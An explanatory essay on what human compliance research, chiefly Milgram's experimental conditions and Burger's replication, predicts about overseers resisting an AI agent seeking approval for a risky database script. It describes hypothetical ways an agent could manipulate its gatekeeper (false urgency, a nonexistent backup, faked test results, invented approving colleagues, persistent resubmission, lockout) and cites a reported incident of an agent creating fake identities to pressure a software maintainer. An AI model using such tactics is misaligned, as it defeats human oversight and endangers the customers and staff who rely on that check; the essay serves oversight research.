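# What human compliance research predicts about overseers resisting manipulative AI

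## Overseers, compliance and the two ways an approval can go wrong

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when something is wrong. In its simplest form, one person can veto the system's actions. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, to maintain the systems its customers rely on. The agent writes a script to delete old records from the customer database, and the script runs only if a software engineer approves it. If some of those records are still in use, she can prevent the damage if she spots the mistake and is willing to keep refusing while the agent argues for approval.

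Researchers have only recently begun to test how people behave in roles like hers. Since the early 1960s, though, psychologists have studied the related question of when people go along with an instruction or request they ought to refuse. Almost all of that work concerns one person pressuring another, and it is hard to work out which findings hold when a machine applies the pressure.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. An overseer is a person responsible for checking what an AI system does. Some overseers only look at results weeks later. A gatekeeper, like the engineer, is an overseer who must approve an action before it goes ahead. The paper lists authority, skill, a correct picture of the situation and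 willingness among the things an overseer needs in order to intervene. Compliance research is mostly about willingness. For example, the engineer may see that the script is wrong and approve it anyway.

### What the agent could do to get a yes

The honest way to get the engineer's approval is to explain the change and attach the test results, but there are many other ways. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with ten everyday tactics for influencing someone after reasons have failed, and an agent could easily use most of them on an engineer. It could play down the script's risks, or warn that customers will lose service at five o'clock unless the script runs. It could write that the rest of the team is waiting and getting annoyed. It could make her doubt her own reading of the code, so that she falls back on its advice. Or it could keep resubmitting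 the script all afternoon.

Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, review slower methods from research on selling and fundraising. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the requester first gets agreement to something small, which makes a larger request more likely to succeed. The agent would begin by asking for a harmless change to a single test record. In the low-ball technique, the requester secures a commitment and only afterwards reveals what it really involves. For example, the engineer writes in the team's channel that she will approve the script, and then learns that it needs full access to the live database. The effect seems to come mostly from the promise being public. In one experiment that Cialdini and Goldstein describe, the technique raised compliance when the requester first obtained a public commitment and lowered it otherwise.

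At least one AI agent has already tried something like this on a real person. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how, during a test in July 2026, an agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

### Compliance, obedience, conformity, persuasion, manipulation

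Compliance is doing what another party asks, whatever the reason. The engineer complies when she clicks "approve", whether she does it because the script is good or because she is tired, so compliance is not in itself a mistake.

Obedience is a narrower category, compliance with someone whom a person believes has the right to give instructions. An engineer obeys when she approves a script because the head of engineering told her to. She also obeys if the agent forwards a forged message from the head of engineering, because obedience depends on who she believes sent it. Cialdini and Goldstein separate authority based on expertise from authority based on rank, and tie obedience to rank. An agent that knows the code better than the engineer has expertise but normally no rank, unless it invokes someone else's. The experimenter in the most famous obedience studies had both, as several scholars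 they cite have pointed out, which makes those studies harder to apply to such an agent.

Conformity means changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others, and it requires no request. The engineer sees that four colleagues have approved the script and adds her own approval. She may take their approvals as evidence that the code is sound, or she may not want to hold up the release. Psychologists call the first motive informational and the second normative, though in practice the two are hard to separate. An agent with a few fake accounts can post the earlier approvals itself.

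Persuasion covers any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this broad sense and distinguishes one kind, rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. For example, the agent shows the engineer its test logs, and she reads them and is convinced. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. The agent manipulates the engineer if it tells her that a backup exists when there is none, or if it holds back its riskiest request until the end of her shift. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices, as when an agent locks the engineer out of her account until she approves.

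Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Some define it as trickery, which covers the false backup but not nagging, where nobody hides anything. Others define it as pressure, which covers nagging but not the false backup. The definition above is close to one that Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in which manipulation is either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Pressure then counts only when it targets something that makes the person unable to resist, such as fatigue. This definition also leaves open whether an AI system has intentions, so that dispute does not have to be settled first.

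"All the tests pass" is rational persuasion if the tests pass and manipulation if the agent has faked the results, but it looks the same on the engineer's screen either way. A plan that relies on her to recognise manipulation therefore gives her a difficult task.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

The engineer commits a wrongful approval when she lets through something that she should have stopped, and a wrongful refusal when she stops something that should have gone ahead. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, handles both errors together, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a gatekeeper refuses and F the share of sound requests that she refuses. Two quantities then describe her:

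d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in the overseer's role, describes d′ as how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and c as where the overseer draws the line between them. A negative c means the overseer leans towards refusing.

Some invented numbers show why both matter. Out of 1,000 requests from the agent, let 10 be harmful.

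| Gatekeeper | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Sound requests refused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 990 |
| Refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of sound requests | 1 | 99 |
| Refuses 97% of harmful and 25% of sound requests | 0.3 | about 250 |

A gatekeeper who refuses every request never commits a wrongful approval, but she is useless because her company gets no work out of the agent and could get the same protection by switching it off. Her refusals also don't help anyone tell harmful requests from sound ones, since she refuses both at the same rate.

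The gatekeepers in the last two rows distinguish bad requests from good ones equally well (d′ is about 2.56 for both), but one is stricter, with c = −0.6 rather than 0. Per thousand requests, she prevents 0.7 more wrongful approvals and makes about 150 more wrongful refusals, so her strictness is worthwhile only if one wrongful approval does more damage than roughly 210 wrongful refusals. That may well be true for a script that can wipe a customer database, but it surely isn't for a change to the wording of a help page.

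A good arrangement, then, has to lower wrongful approvals without raising wrongful refusals too far. A convincing lie makes harmful requests look more like sound ones and so lowers d′, while pressure mostly moves the line towards approval. Telling the engineer to be more suspicious moves the line back, but also makes her refuse more sound requests. Giving her a better way to check the facts can raise d′ and reduce both errors, although giving her more to read doesn't necessarily improve the check. *Beyond Accuracy* hypothesizes that a detailed account of how the work was done gives the overseer more to verify, and so pushes it towards rejecting correct work.

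Excessive stopping also leads people to remove the gates that get in their way. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has long asked its users for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses those permissions. These users were avoiding interruptions, not refusals, but a gatekeeper who rejects sound work gives her colleagues a stronger reason to bypass her.

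A study can measure wrongful approvals and overlook wrongful refusals. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while the company's own automated check refused 89%. The testers therefore wrongly approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, a very poor result given that nobody was pressing them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic's engineers, uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying attention to what they approve. But Anthropic sells the automated check, and its comparison doesn't count the safe commands that the testers or the check stopped. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns against this kind of scoring because a test that counts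 only the errors caught rewards suspicion. It recommends planting true but surprising statements beside the false ones. It also treats a refusal as a false alarm when no written rule is broken, and recommends raising the matter with whoever owns the decision, which the engineer can often do instead of approving or refusing.

An approval rate alone is even less informative. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably routine, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they are clearly able to refuse.

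### What compliance research can predict

Four older bodies of evidence bear on the engineer's post. The first is Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. *Obedience to Authority*, by Uzelac and Yang, reports that 65% of the volunteers in the baseline version went on to the last switch. The second is a set of later, milder versions, run by Jerry Burger in the United States and a Polish team in 2015, among others, which still found high obedience. The third is the hospital studies, in which a caller posing as a doctor ordered nurses to give a patient too much of a drug. The fourth is tests of social engineering, which means getting access or information by persuading or deceiving people instead of breaking technical defences. The testers ask for items such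 as passwords and keys and record who hands them over.

Almost all of these studies include only requests that people should refuse, so they measure wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals. If a change in the situation doubles the number of people who refuse, it may have made people better at recognizing bad orders or just more likely to refuse any order.

Engineers would probably overestimate how often they would refuse if they were only asked what they would do, though asking is much easier than testing them. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), 27% of people who imagined being asked to hand over an unlocked phone for a search predicted that they would agree, but 92% of those who were actually asked complied. The gap persisted in a further experiment that paid people for their predictions. A likely reason is that people who only imagine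 the request don't feel how awkward it is to refuse. Managers also predict how people will respond when they design an approval step, so they are open to the same error.

Observed behaviour is better evidence, but Milgram's laboratory differs from the engineer's desk in nearly every way, including the people, the kind of pressure, the act and the setting. Only the direction of an effect can carry over, meaning whether a feature of the situation makes people more or less likely to give in. We can be more confident in that direction when it has been the same in several otherwise different settings. For instance, people complied more when they were further from the victim, both in Milgram's experiments and in a virtual-reality version. An experiment could test the corresponding prediction that the engineer will approve the script more readily if her screen shows a count of database rows than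 if it shows the names of the customers whose records will disappear.

The rough size of an effect sometimes carries over too, if the effect is large and found repeatedly, but a rate for a particular AI system never does. Milgram's obedience rate, the share of participants who followed instructions to the end point of the study, ranged from 0% to 92.5% across variations of one experiment. The 65% figure comes from one of those variations and can't be used to estimate how many engineers would approve the script.

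## Milgram's conditions: what raised and lowered obedience

Between August 1961 and May 1962 Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. He moved the victim closer, sent the experimenter out of the room, added people who refused to take part, and let someone else press the switch. Popular accounts usually describe one version and its obedience rate, but comparing the versions is more useful to engineers because it shows which arrangements led people to stop.

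### What happened in a session

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first 40 participants as men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and engineers. They had answered an advertisement or a letter about a study of memory. Each got $4.50 and knew he would keep it even if he refused to continue. A biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter. An accountant whom Milgram had trained to play the victim posed as another volunteer. He and the participant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.

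The participant watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and fix an electrode to his wrist. The participant then sat in the main room at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". To make the machine convincing, the experimenter gave the participant one real shock of 45 volts. The participant read out pairs of words, tested the learner on them, and was told to give a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner gave about three wrong answers for each right one, following a set schedule.

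In the version researchers usually treat as the baseline, the participant could hear the learner's voice. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* reports that the learner grunted at 75 volts, complained loudly at 120 and demanded to be released at 150. Scientific American's *Culture of Shock* quotes that demand as "Experimenter, get me out of here!" The learner screamed at 285 volts and soon fell silent. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

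If the participant hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four scripted sentences, called prods. The session ended when the participant still refused after the fourth prod or had pressed the 450-volt switch three times. A participant who stopped at 435 volts counted as defiant, as did one who stopped at 150.

Participants counted as obedient only if they pressed all 30 switches, whereas the engineer can make a wrongful approval with one click. The obedience rates therefore leave out people who gave several shocks to a protesting man and then refused.

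In Milgram's first version, the learner didn't speak and only pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts. None of the 40 participants stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 went to the end, which is one source of the well-known 65% figure. In a later version where the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start, 26 also went to the end. In the baseline version, where participants heard his voice, 25 of 40 did, or 62.5%.

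### The counts

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports the counts for every version, taken from the handwritten data sheets in Yale's archive. The table lists fourteen of these versions.

| What Milgram changed | Number in archive | Number in 1974 book | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: learner in next room, voice heard | 2 | 2 | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner only pounds on the wall | 1 | 1 | 26 of 40 | 65% |
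| Learner in the same room | 3 | 3 | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds learner's hand on a shock plate | 4 | 4 | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 24 | none | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Another person presses the switch | 13 | 18 | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 14 | 11 | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, reachable by telephone | 18 | 7 | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
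| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 19 | none | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two peers refuse | 7 | 17 | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 15 | 15 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Experimenter leaves a peer in charge | 17 | none | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| A peer gives orders on his own initiative | 22 | 13 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 23 | 10 | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |

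Milgram's conditions have two sets of numbers, which causes a lot of confusion. *The Obedience Experiments* (Gibson, 2019) explains that the archive numbers seem to follow the order in which Milgram ran the conditions, while Milgram's book regrouped them by theme. "Condition 7" can therefore mean either two refusing peers or an experimenter on the telephone. Milgram's book also leaves out five conditions.

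### Distance from the victim

Hearing the learner made almost no difference. Of 40 participants, 26 obeyed without his voice and 25 with it. The count fell to 16 when he sat close by in the same room, and to 12 when the participant had to hold the learner's hand down on the plate to deliver the shock. The nearest equivalent for the engineer might be a desk beside the support staff who answer the phone when customers lose their data.

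Milgram never published the version in which each participant brought along a friend, relative or neighbour. According to the newsletter Experimental History, which draws on Gina Perry's book about the archive, a second experimenter, sometimes Milgram himself, waited until the pair had separated, then told the learner that the shocks were fake and when to protest, scream and go quiet. Only 3 of 20 participants went to the end. But one participant counted as defiant gave two more shocks after his friend had begged him by name to stop, and a father went up to 165 volts with his son as the learner. The comparable case at work is a script that will delete the records of people the engineer knows.

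Obedience was highest when participants read out the words while one of Milgram's actors gave the shocks. In this condition, 37 of 40 continued to the end, and afterwards they said the responsibility belonged to the man who pressed the switch. The engineer is partly in their position whenever she approves something that the agent then carries out, although in her case nothing happens without her approval.

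### The person giving the orders

When the experimenter let participants choose any shock level, just one of the 40 used 450 volts. The average shock was below 60 volts, and 38 participants never went past 150. This is strong evidence against the idea that people were looking for an excuse to hurt someone, but weaker evidence about resisting pressure, because the experimenter didn't apply any. Gibson calls this condition the closest thing Milgram had to a real control group.

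The "group choice" condition, which appears in the archive but not in the book, is more like gatekeeping. Three teachers each named a shock level, and the lowest of the three applied. Two of them were actors, who went first and always asked for an increase. The participant could hold the level down by naming a low number, and 33 of 40 stopped short of 450 volts. The equivalent at the engineer's company would be an agent that offers several options, including leaving the records alone, and a rule that the most cautious reviewer's choice stands.

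Obedience also fell when the experimenter left the building and gave his orders by telephone (9 of 40 obeyed) or on a recording (15 of 40). He could often get a reluctant person to resume by coming back into the room. Gibson's summary of the book and a textbook table, Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, both give 20.5% for the telephone version, but 9 of 40 is 22.5%. A text message from an agent is probably more like the telephone call, and a manager who walks over to ask why the script is still waiting is more like the experimenter in the room.

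### Colleagues who refuse

In the condition with refusing peers, three people shared the teacher's job. One actor read out the words, a second told the learner whether he was right, and the participant gave the shocks. After the 150-volt shock, the first actor told the experimenter that he wouldn't go on and sat down elsewhere in the room. The second quit after 210 volts, saying, "I'm not willing to shock that man against his will." Each time, the experimenter ordered whoever was left to continue. Of the 40 participants, 36 refused to finish, compared with 15 of 40 in the baseline.

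Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) suggests several reasons: the actors put the idea of refusing into the participant's head, he could see that nothing bad happened to them, and because they stayed in the room, he would have had to continue in front of two people who disapproved. The condition can't separate these reasons or show whether one refusal would have been enough, which Burger later tried to find out in a replication.

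Four of the participants who refused credited the actors. Most of the others denied that the actors had made the difference, and at least a few of them were probably wrong, since only about 15 people would have refused without them. So asking gatekeepers afterwards is not a reliable way to learn what helped them refuse.

Peers who urged obedience had much less effect than peers who refused. When two actors urged the participant to obey, 29 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock, four more than in the baseline. In the engineer's case, the refusing peers would be two other reviewers who openly rejected the script before it reached her. At least if someone is already pressing her to approve it, an agent might gain less by inventing colleagues who approve than it would lose from those two refusals.

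### Superiors who disagree

Milgram also ran a version with two experimenters, who wore identical coats and were about the same age and height. They agreed until the 150-volt shock, when one told the participant to continue and the other told him to stop. By the book's account, one of the 20 participants had already quit, 18 stopped at that point, and one stopped a step later. Some participants tried to work out which experimenter was the boss.

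The book, Macmillan's table and the Scientific American article all give the obedience rate for this condition as zero, while Haslam and colleagues give 4 of 20. The figures differ because the condition had two parts. The first ended at 150 volts, so nobody could have reached 450 in it. Haslam and colleagues therefore counted the second part, in which four people went to the end. Their 20% is the better figure to compare with the other rates, because the procedure guaranteed the zero. The best evidence that the experimenters' disagreement itself stopped people is still the 18 who broke off as soon as it began.

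An experimenter's dissent lowered obedience only when he was still running the experiment, though. In another condition, the expected fourth person cancelled, so the two experimenters tossed a coin and the loser took the learner's chair. When he demanded to be let out, his colleague ordered the participant to go on, and 13 of 20 participants (65%) went to 450 volts, a rate no lower than with an ordinary learner. In the engineer's company, the equivalent of the dissenting experimenter is a second manager with an equal say over the release, not a manager whose team merely suffers the consequences.

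In two conditions, the experimenter ordered participants to stop while someone without authority wanted them to continue, and all 40 participants stopped. This suggests that an engineer whose manager calls a halt would have little trouble ignoring an AI agent's requests to continue.

### What the regression adds

Haslam and colleagues then combined the conditions in one analysis, leaving out the two just mentioned because continuing in those meant disobeying the experimenter. In the remaining 21 conditions, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to 450 volts. This average means little, since Milgram chose his conditions to push the rate up or down.

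They coded each condition for 14 features and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds of obeying when the others stay the same. The odds are the number who obeyed divided by the number who refused, so the baseline odds are 25/15, or 1.67. Eight features had a statistically significant effect. The multipliers below follow from the paper's coefficients.

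| Feature | Conditions with it | Odds of obeying multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody orders higher shocks | 3 | 0.06 |
| Two peers refuse | 1 | 0.08 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 1 | 0.13 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 1 | 0.13 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 4 | 0.32 |
| A peer acts as the authority | 2 | 3.9 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 1 | 9.2 |
| Learner is physically closer | four distances compared | no single multiplier; odds fall as he gets closer |

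The refusing peers show how to read it. Their coefficient is −2.49, and exp(−2.49) is about 0.083.

odds = 1.67 × 0.083 ≈ 0.138

share obeying = 0.138 / (1 + 0.138) ≈ 12%

Milgram observed 10% obedience in the condition with refusing peers. The calculation is only approximate because it starts from the raw count in the baseline condition instead of the regression's estimate for that condition, which depends on the fit to all 21 conditions and isn't reported in the paper. We can work out that estimate, though. Only one condition had refusing peers, so the regression has to fit that condition's 10% exactly. Its odds are 4/36, and dividing them by 0.083 gives baseline odds of about 1.34, or 57% obeying instead of 62.5%.

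The coefficient comes from the same 40 people whose behaviour it seems to predict, so the near match between 12% and 10% is not a successful prediction. Three other features in the table also each occur in only one condition, and for all four the regression adds little to comparing the counts directly.

Features of the experimenter and his distance from the participant explained about as much of the variation in obedience as features of the learner and his closeness. An employer who limits how an AI agent may pressure an engineer, but leaves her unable to see who will be hurt, is probably neglecting half of the problem.

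### Prestige and legitimacy

The prestige of the setting is one of two factors that textbooks emphasise but that did not come out as expected. The regression found no significant effect of prestige. Writers usually conclude that it matters by comparing the rate at Yale with the rate in a run-down office in Bridgeport, where Milgram repeated the experiment with no visible link to Yale and 19 of 40 participants obeyed. The Bridgeport sessions used the heart-trouble script, with which 26 of 40 had obeyed at Yale. But Milgram had also run that script at Yale with different actors, and then 20 of 40 obeyed. The number who obeyed therefore fell by six with a change of actors and by seven with a change of building. For the engineer, the equivalent of the setting's prestige is the reputation of the company that built the agent, and Milgram's data give no good reason to think that it would sway her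 much.

The result on legitimacy is stranger, because in the regression people obeyed more when a peer gave the orders than when a scientist did. Milgram had concluded the reverse, writing that "orders originating outside of authority lose all force." His evidence was the condition in which a supposed fellow volunteer proposed raising the shocks each time, and only 4 of 20 participants followed that man to the end.

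Haslam and colleagues warn that their finding of greater obedience to a peer than to a scientist may be unreliable. Without adjusting for other features, the difference is small and runs the other way, with 38% obeying a peer and 44% a scientist. The scientist had left the room in both peer conditions, so the regression in effect compares a present peer with an absent scientist. When the scientist was absent, 24 of 80 participants obeyed with no peer in charge, compared with 11 of 20 when the scientist had put a peer in charge. *Revisiting Milgram’s shocking obedience experiments*, the researchers' summary for a general audience in The Conversation, makes only the safer claim that obedience was no higher under a more legitimate authority.

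They explain the 4 of 20 by saying that nobody in that condition gave a firm direction to increase the shocks. This is hard to accept, because Milgram's book describes the peer as insisting on his system throughout and keeping up a "continuous barrage of persuasive argument". A simpler explanation is that the experimenter had given one peer the right to choose the levels but not the other. The numbers are small (11 of 20 against 4 of 20), but the distinction would matter for the engineer, who could be dealing with an agent that her manager has told to clean up the database or one that thought of the clean-up itself. Companies routinely delegate tasks to agents in the first way, so an agent's lack of rank may protect her less than Milgram's conclusion implies.

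### How far to trust the comparisons

Samples of 20 or 40 leave a lot of room for chance. A standard 95% interval runs from about 47% to 76% for the baseline's 25 of 40, and from about 8% to 42% for a result of 4 of 20. The drop from the baseline to the condition with two refusing peers is far too big to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain the gap between the telephone and recording conditions, or between Yale and Bridgeport.

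Milgram also mostly changed one thing at a time from the baseline, and sometimes several at once. A factorial experiment would have crossed the features with each other, for example by having peers refuse both with the experimenter present and with him away. Without that, nobody can tell from his data whether two protections together work better than the stronger one alone, which the engineer's employer would want to know.

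The conditions probably also differed in how believable they were. Haslam and colleagues point out that Milgram's notes describe some of them as hard for participants to take seriously, and that their own analysis has no measure of belief. Milgram thought the experimenter's exit looked awkward in the condition with the self-appointed peer, so some of the 16 participants who refused there may have been suspicious of the set-up.

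Milgram's baseline obedience rate was partly his own choice. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a review of how social psychologists came to portray human nature so bleakly, cites archival work by Nestar Russell suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance. This weakens the 62.5% figure more than the comparisons between conditions, because most of the conditions started from the same adjusted procedure.

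Finally, the sessions didn't follow the script as closely as Milgram's publications suggest. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, so participants in the same condition did not all face the same pressure. Participants departed from the script too. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on a study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 sessions from four conditions close to the baseline. Each shock involved five steps for the participant: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. No obedient participant did all five correctly throughout. They skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of their shocks, most often by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming and couldn't hear it. The experimenter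 rarely corrected them.

Participants who eventually refused made such errors in 30.6% of the shocks they gave. Errors were rare early in a session and became common once the protests grew loud, and those who quit had spent less time in that later part. Their error rate is therefore not good evidence that careful people are better at refusing. The pattern within the obedient sessions is more informative, because these men kept pressing the switch reliably while making more and more errors in the checks around it. The engineer would be doing the same if she kept clicking "approve" on the agent's scripts after she had stopped opening the test results.

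## Burger's replication, the Polish studies and a robot giving the orders

Milgram tested American men more than sixty years ago, which leaves open whether people today would still obey. University ethics committees no longer allow his full procedure, but psychologists in the United States and Poland have run shorter, gentler versions since 2006, and most people still obeyed. The Polish team also used a room layout that Milgram never tested and, in one experiment, had a robot give the orders.

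### Stopping at 150 volts

Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University in California, used Milgram's own data to find a way round the ethical problem. In the version where the learner mentioned heart trouble, 33 of 40 participants continued after he demanded to be let out at 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went all the way to 450 volts. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore ended each session once the participant had either refused or shown a willingness to go past 150 volts. This spared participants the learner's screams, and Burger could use the 79% to estimate how many of those willing to continue would have reached 450 volts.

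Seventy adults took part, 40 of them in the basic version. Burger paid each participant $50 and told them repeatedly that they could leave at any time and keep the money. Even so, 28 of the 40 (70%) were ready to continue after the learner's demand, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's version. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. Of Milgram's 33, 79% went on to 450 volts. At the same rate, about 22 of Burger's 28 might have gone that far, which is roughly 55% of his 40 participants, against 65% of Milgram's. This estimate is loose because a 95% interval for the 79%, which comes from only 33 people, runs from about 62% to 89%. That puts the estimate anywhere from 43% to 62%, even before allowing for chance in Burger's own sample.

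Like Burger's participants, the engineer has an explicit right to refuse. Burger's result suggests that having the right won't be enough to make most people use it.

Two critics replied in the same issue of the journal. Alan Elms, who scheduled Milgram's first participants as his assistant in 1961, argues in *Obedience Lite* (2009) that Burger's screening raised the obedience rate. Burger turned away anyone who had heard of Milgram's experiments and anyone who seemed likely to find the session upsetting, and Elms expects that both groups would have refused more often than the people who remained. Burger also used a sample shock of 15 volts, which Elms compares to a slight tickle, while Milgram's 45 volts was unpleasant, so some of Burger's participants may have thought the machine fairly harmless. The other critic, Miller (2009), points out in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram”* that the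 screening removed well over half of the volunteers.

For these reasons, the gap between 70% and 82.5% is not a good measure of how much people have changed. The screening probably raised the rate and the reminders about leaving probably lowered it, but nobody knows by how much. Burger's result does show that most of a carefully selected group continued after the learner asked to be released, although they knew they could leave and keep their money.

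Elms and Miller also object that Burger removed the distress. Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and argued, and many obeyed anyway, which Milgram counted among his main findings. Burger's sessions ended before most of that could happen. This objection is serious if the aim is to explain wartime atrocities, as Milgram's was, but it matters much less for the engineer, who is unlikely to be in anguish when she approves a script. In this respect, Burger's milder procedure is closer to her job than Milgram's.

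The 150-volt mark may be useful to her employer. Miller cites Dominic Packer's analysis of eight of Milgram's conditions, in which 37% of the people who refused did so at 150 volts. The next most common stopping point, 315 volts, accounted for 11%. Packer also found no association between refusal and the learner's growing expressions of pain. People seem to have reacted more to the learner's demand to stop than to signs that he was suffering. If that carries over, the engineer is more likely to reject a script after a customer writes "do not delete our records" than after she sees a rising error count. But passing 150 volts may only have separated the people who were going to refuse from those who weren't, without causing anyone to obey later.

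### One colleague who refuses

Burger's other 30 participants first watched an actor, posing as a second volunteer, begin as the teacher and soon refuse to continue. The experimenter then asked the real participant to take over. Burger expected this to lower obedience, as Milgram's two refusing peers had. But 19 of the 30 (63.3%) went on past 150 volts, which is not reliably different from the 70% who did so without seeing a refusal.

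The two experiments differed in more than the number of refusers.

| | Milgram's two refusers | Burger's one refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One after the 150-volt shock, one after 210 volts | Before the participant had pressed any switch |
| Learner's protests by then | He had demanded to be let out | He had not yet asked to be let out |
| Where the study stopped measuring | 450 volts | Just after 150 volts |
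| Obeyed with refusers present | 4 of 40 | 19 of 30 |
| Obeyed without them | 26 of 40 (Milgram's own comparison) | 28 of 40 |

Miller adds that Burger deliberately made the refusal less dramatic than Milgram's, and concludes that with so many changes the two results can't be compared. This seems right about the number of refusers, because nobody can tell from these experiments whether a second refuser would have reduced obedience in Burger's condition.

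The timing was probably at least as important as the number. Burger wanted to make refusing easier by showing it early, but his actor quit when the learner had done little more than grunt. A participant could easily conclude that the other volunteer was squeamish. Milgram's first actor quit just after the learner had demanded to be released, so his refusal backed up that demand. Miller similarly suggests that Burger's participants did not yet feel enough conflict to be looking for a way out. Burger also stopped at 150 volts, so he could not have seen any effect that took longer to build up.

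Burger's explanation is that participants could learn little from one refusal about what people normally do, whereas ten refusals out of ten would have made the norm clear. Miller agrees that the single refusal may have been too weak but thinks fewer than ten would be enough.

It is also possible that the single refuser did help and the experiment was too small to detect it. The observed drop was about 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 29 points to a rise of 16. A 29-point drop would matter a great deal to the engineer's company.

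Burger's condition is most like one where the engineer's colleague rejected an early draft of the script with a vague remark and left the agent to try someone else. That gives her no strong reason to refuse too. If two colleagues reject the same script in front of her after a customer has objected, her situation is much closer to Milgram's condition. An experiment without shocks could vary the timing and number of refusals separately to show which matters.

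### How people responded to the prods

Burger's experimenter used Milgram's four prods word for word and in the same order. Haslam, Reicher and Birney's *Nothing by mere authority* reports that the share of participants who continued fell with each prod. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Haslam who analysed Milgram's archive.) Nobody continued after the fourth prod, the only one that is clearly an order.

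People hear the fourth prod only after resisting the other three, so they are an unusually stubborn group, and their refusals don't by themselves show that orders backfire. An invented example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 people hesitate, of whom 20 have firmly decided to stop and 80 are wavering, and that any prod, however it is worded, gets a waverer to continue four times out of five. The first prod then works on 64 people, leaving 16 waverers among the 36 who remain. The second works on about 13 of those 36, so the success rate drops from 64% to 36%, and it keeps falling with each later prod as fewer waverers remain.

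| Prod | Burger's participants who continued | Would continue if wording made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 64% | 64% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 46% | 36% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 10% | 11% |
| "You have no other choice, you must go on" | 0% | 2% |

Only the first figure in the last column matches by design, but the others are also fairly close, so Burger's data can't show that the wording mattered.

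Haslam, Reicher and Birney tested the wording directly by giving each participant only one of the prods. They asked 100 volunteers to look at 30 pictures of groups online and choose an insulting word for each. The task became steadily more unpleasant, as the pictures began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park. After every picture, the participant saw the same prod and could click to continue or stop. People who read "The experiment requires that you continue" went further than those who read the polite request or the order. This is some evidence that appealing to the purpose of the work is effective. The evidence that an order does worse than a polite request is weaker, because the clear differences all involved the "experiment requires" prod.

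Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, object that this online task had little in common with Milgram's, since nobody came to harm and no authority applied real pressure. They also offer another reason why the fourth prod failed, which is that "You have no other choice" contradicted the experimenter's promise that participants could leave whenever they wanted. Miller had noticed the same contradiction in Burger's procedure.

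An agent that told the engineer she had no choice would run into the same problem, because the approval step exists to give her one. She would probably find it harder to dismiss a message saying that the migration can't finish without her approval, which resembles the second prod. Blocking agents from making threats and giving orders would not prevent that kind of pressure.

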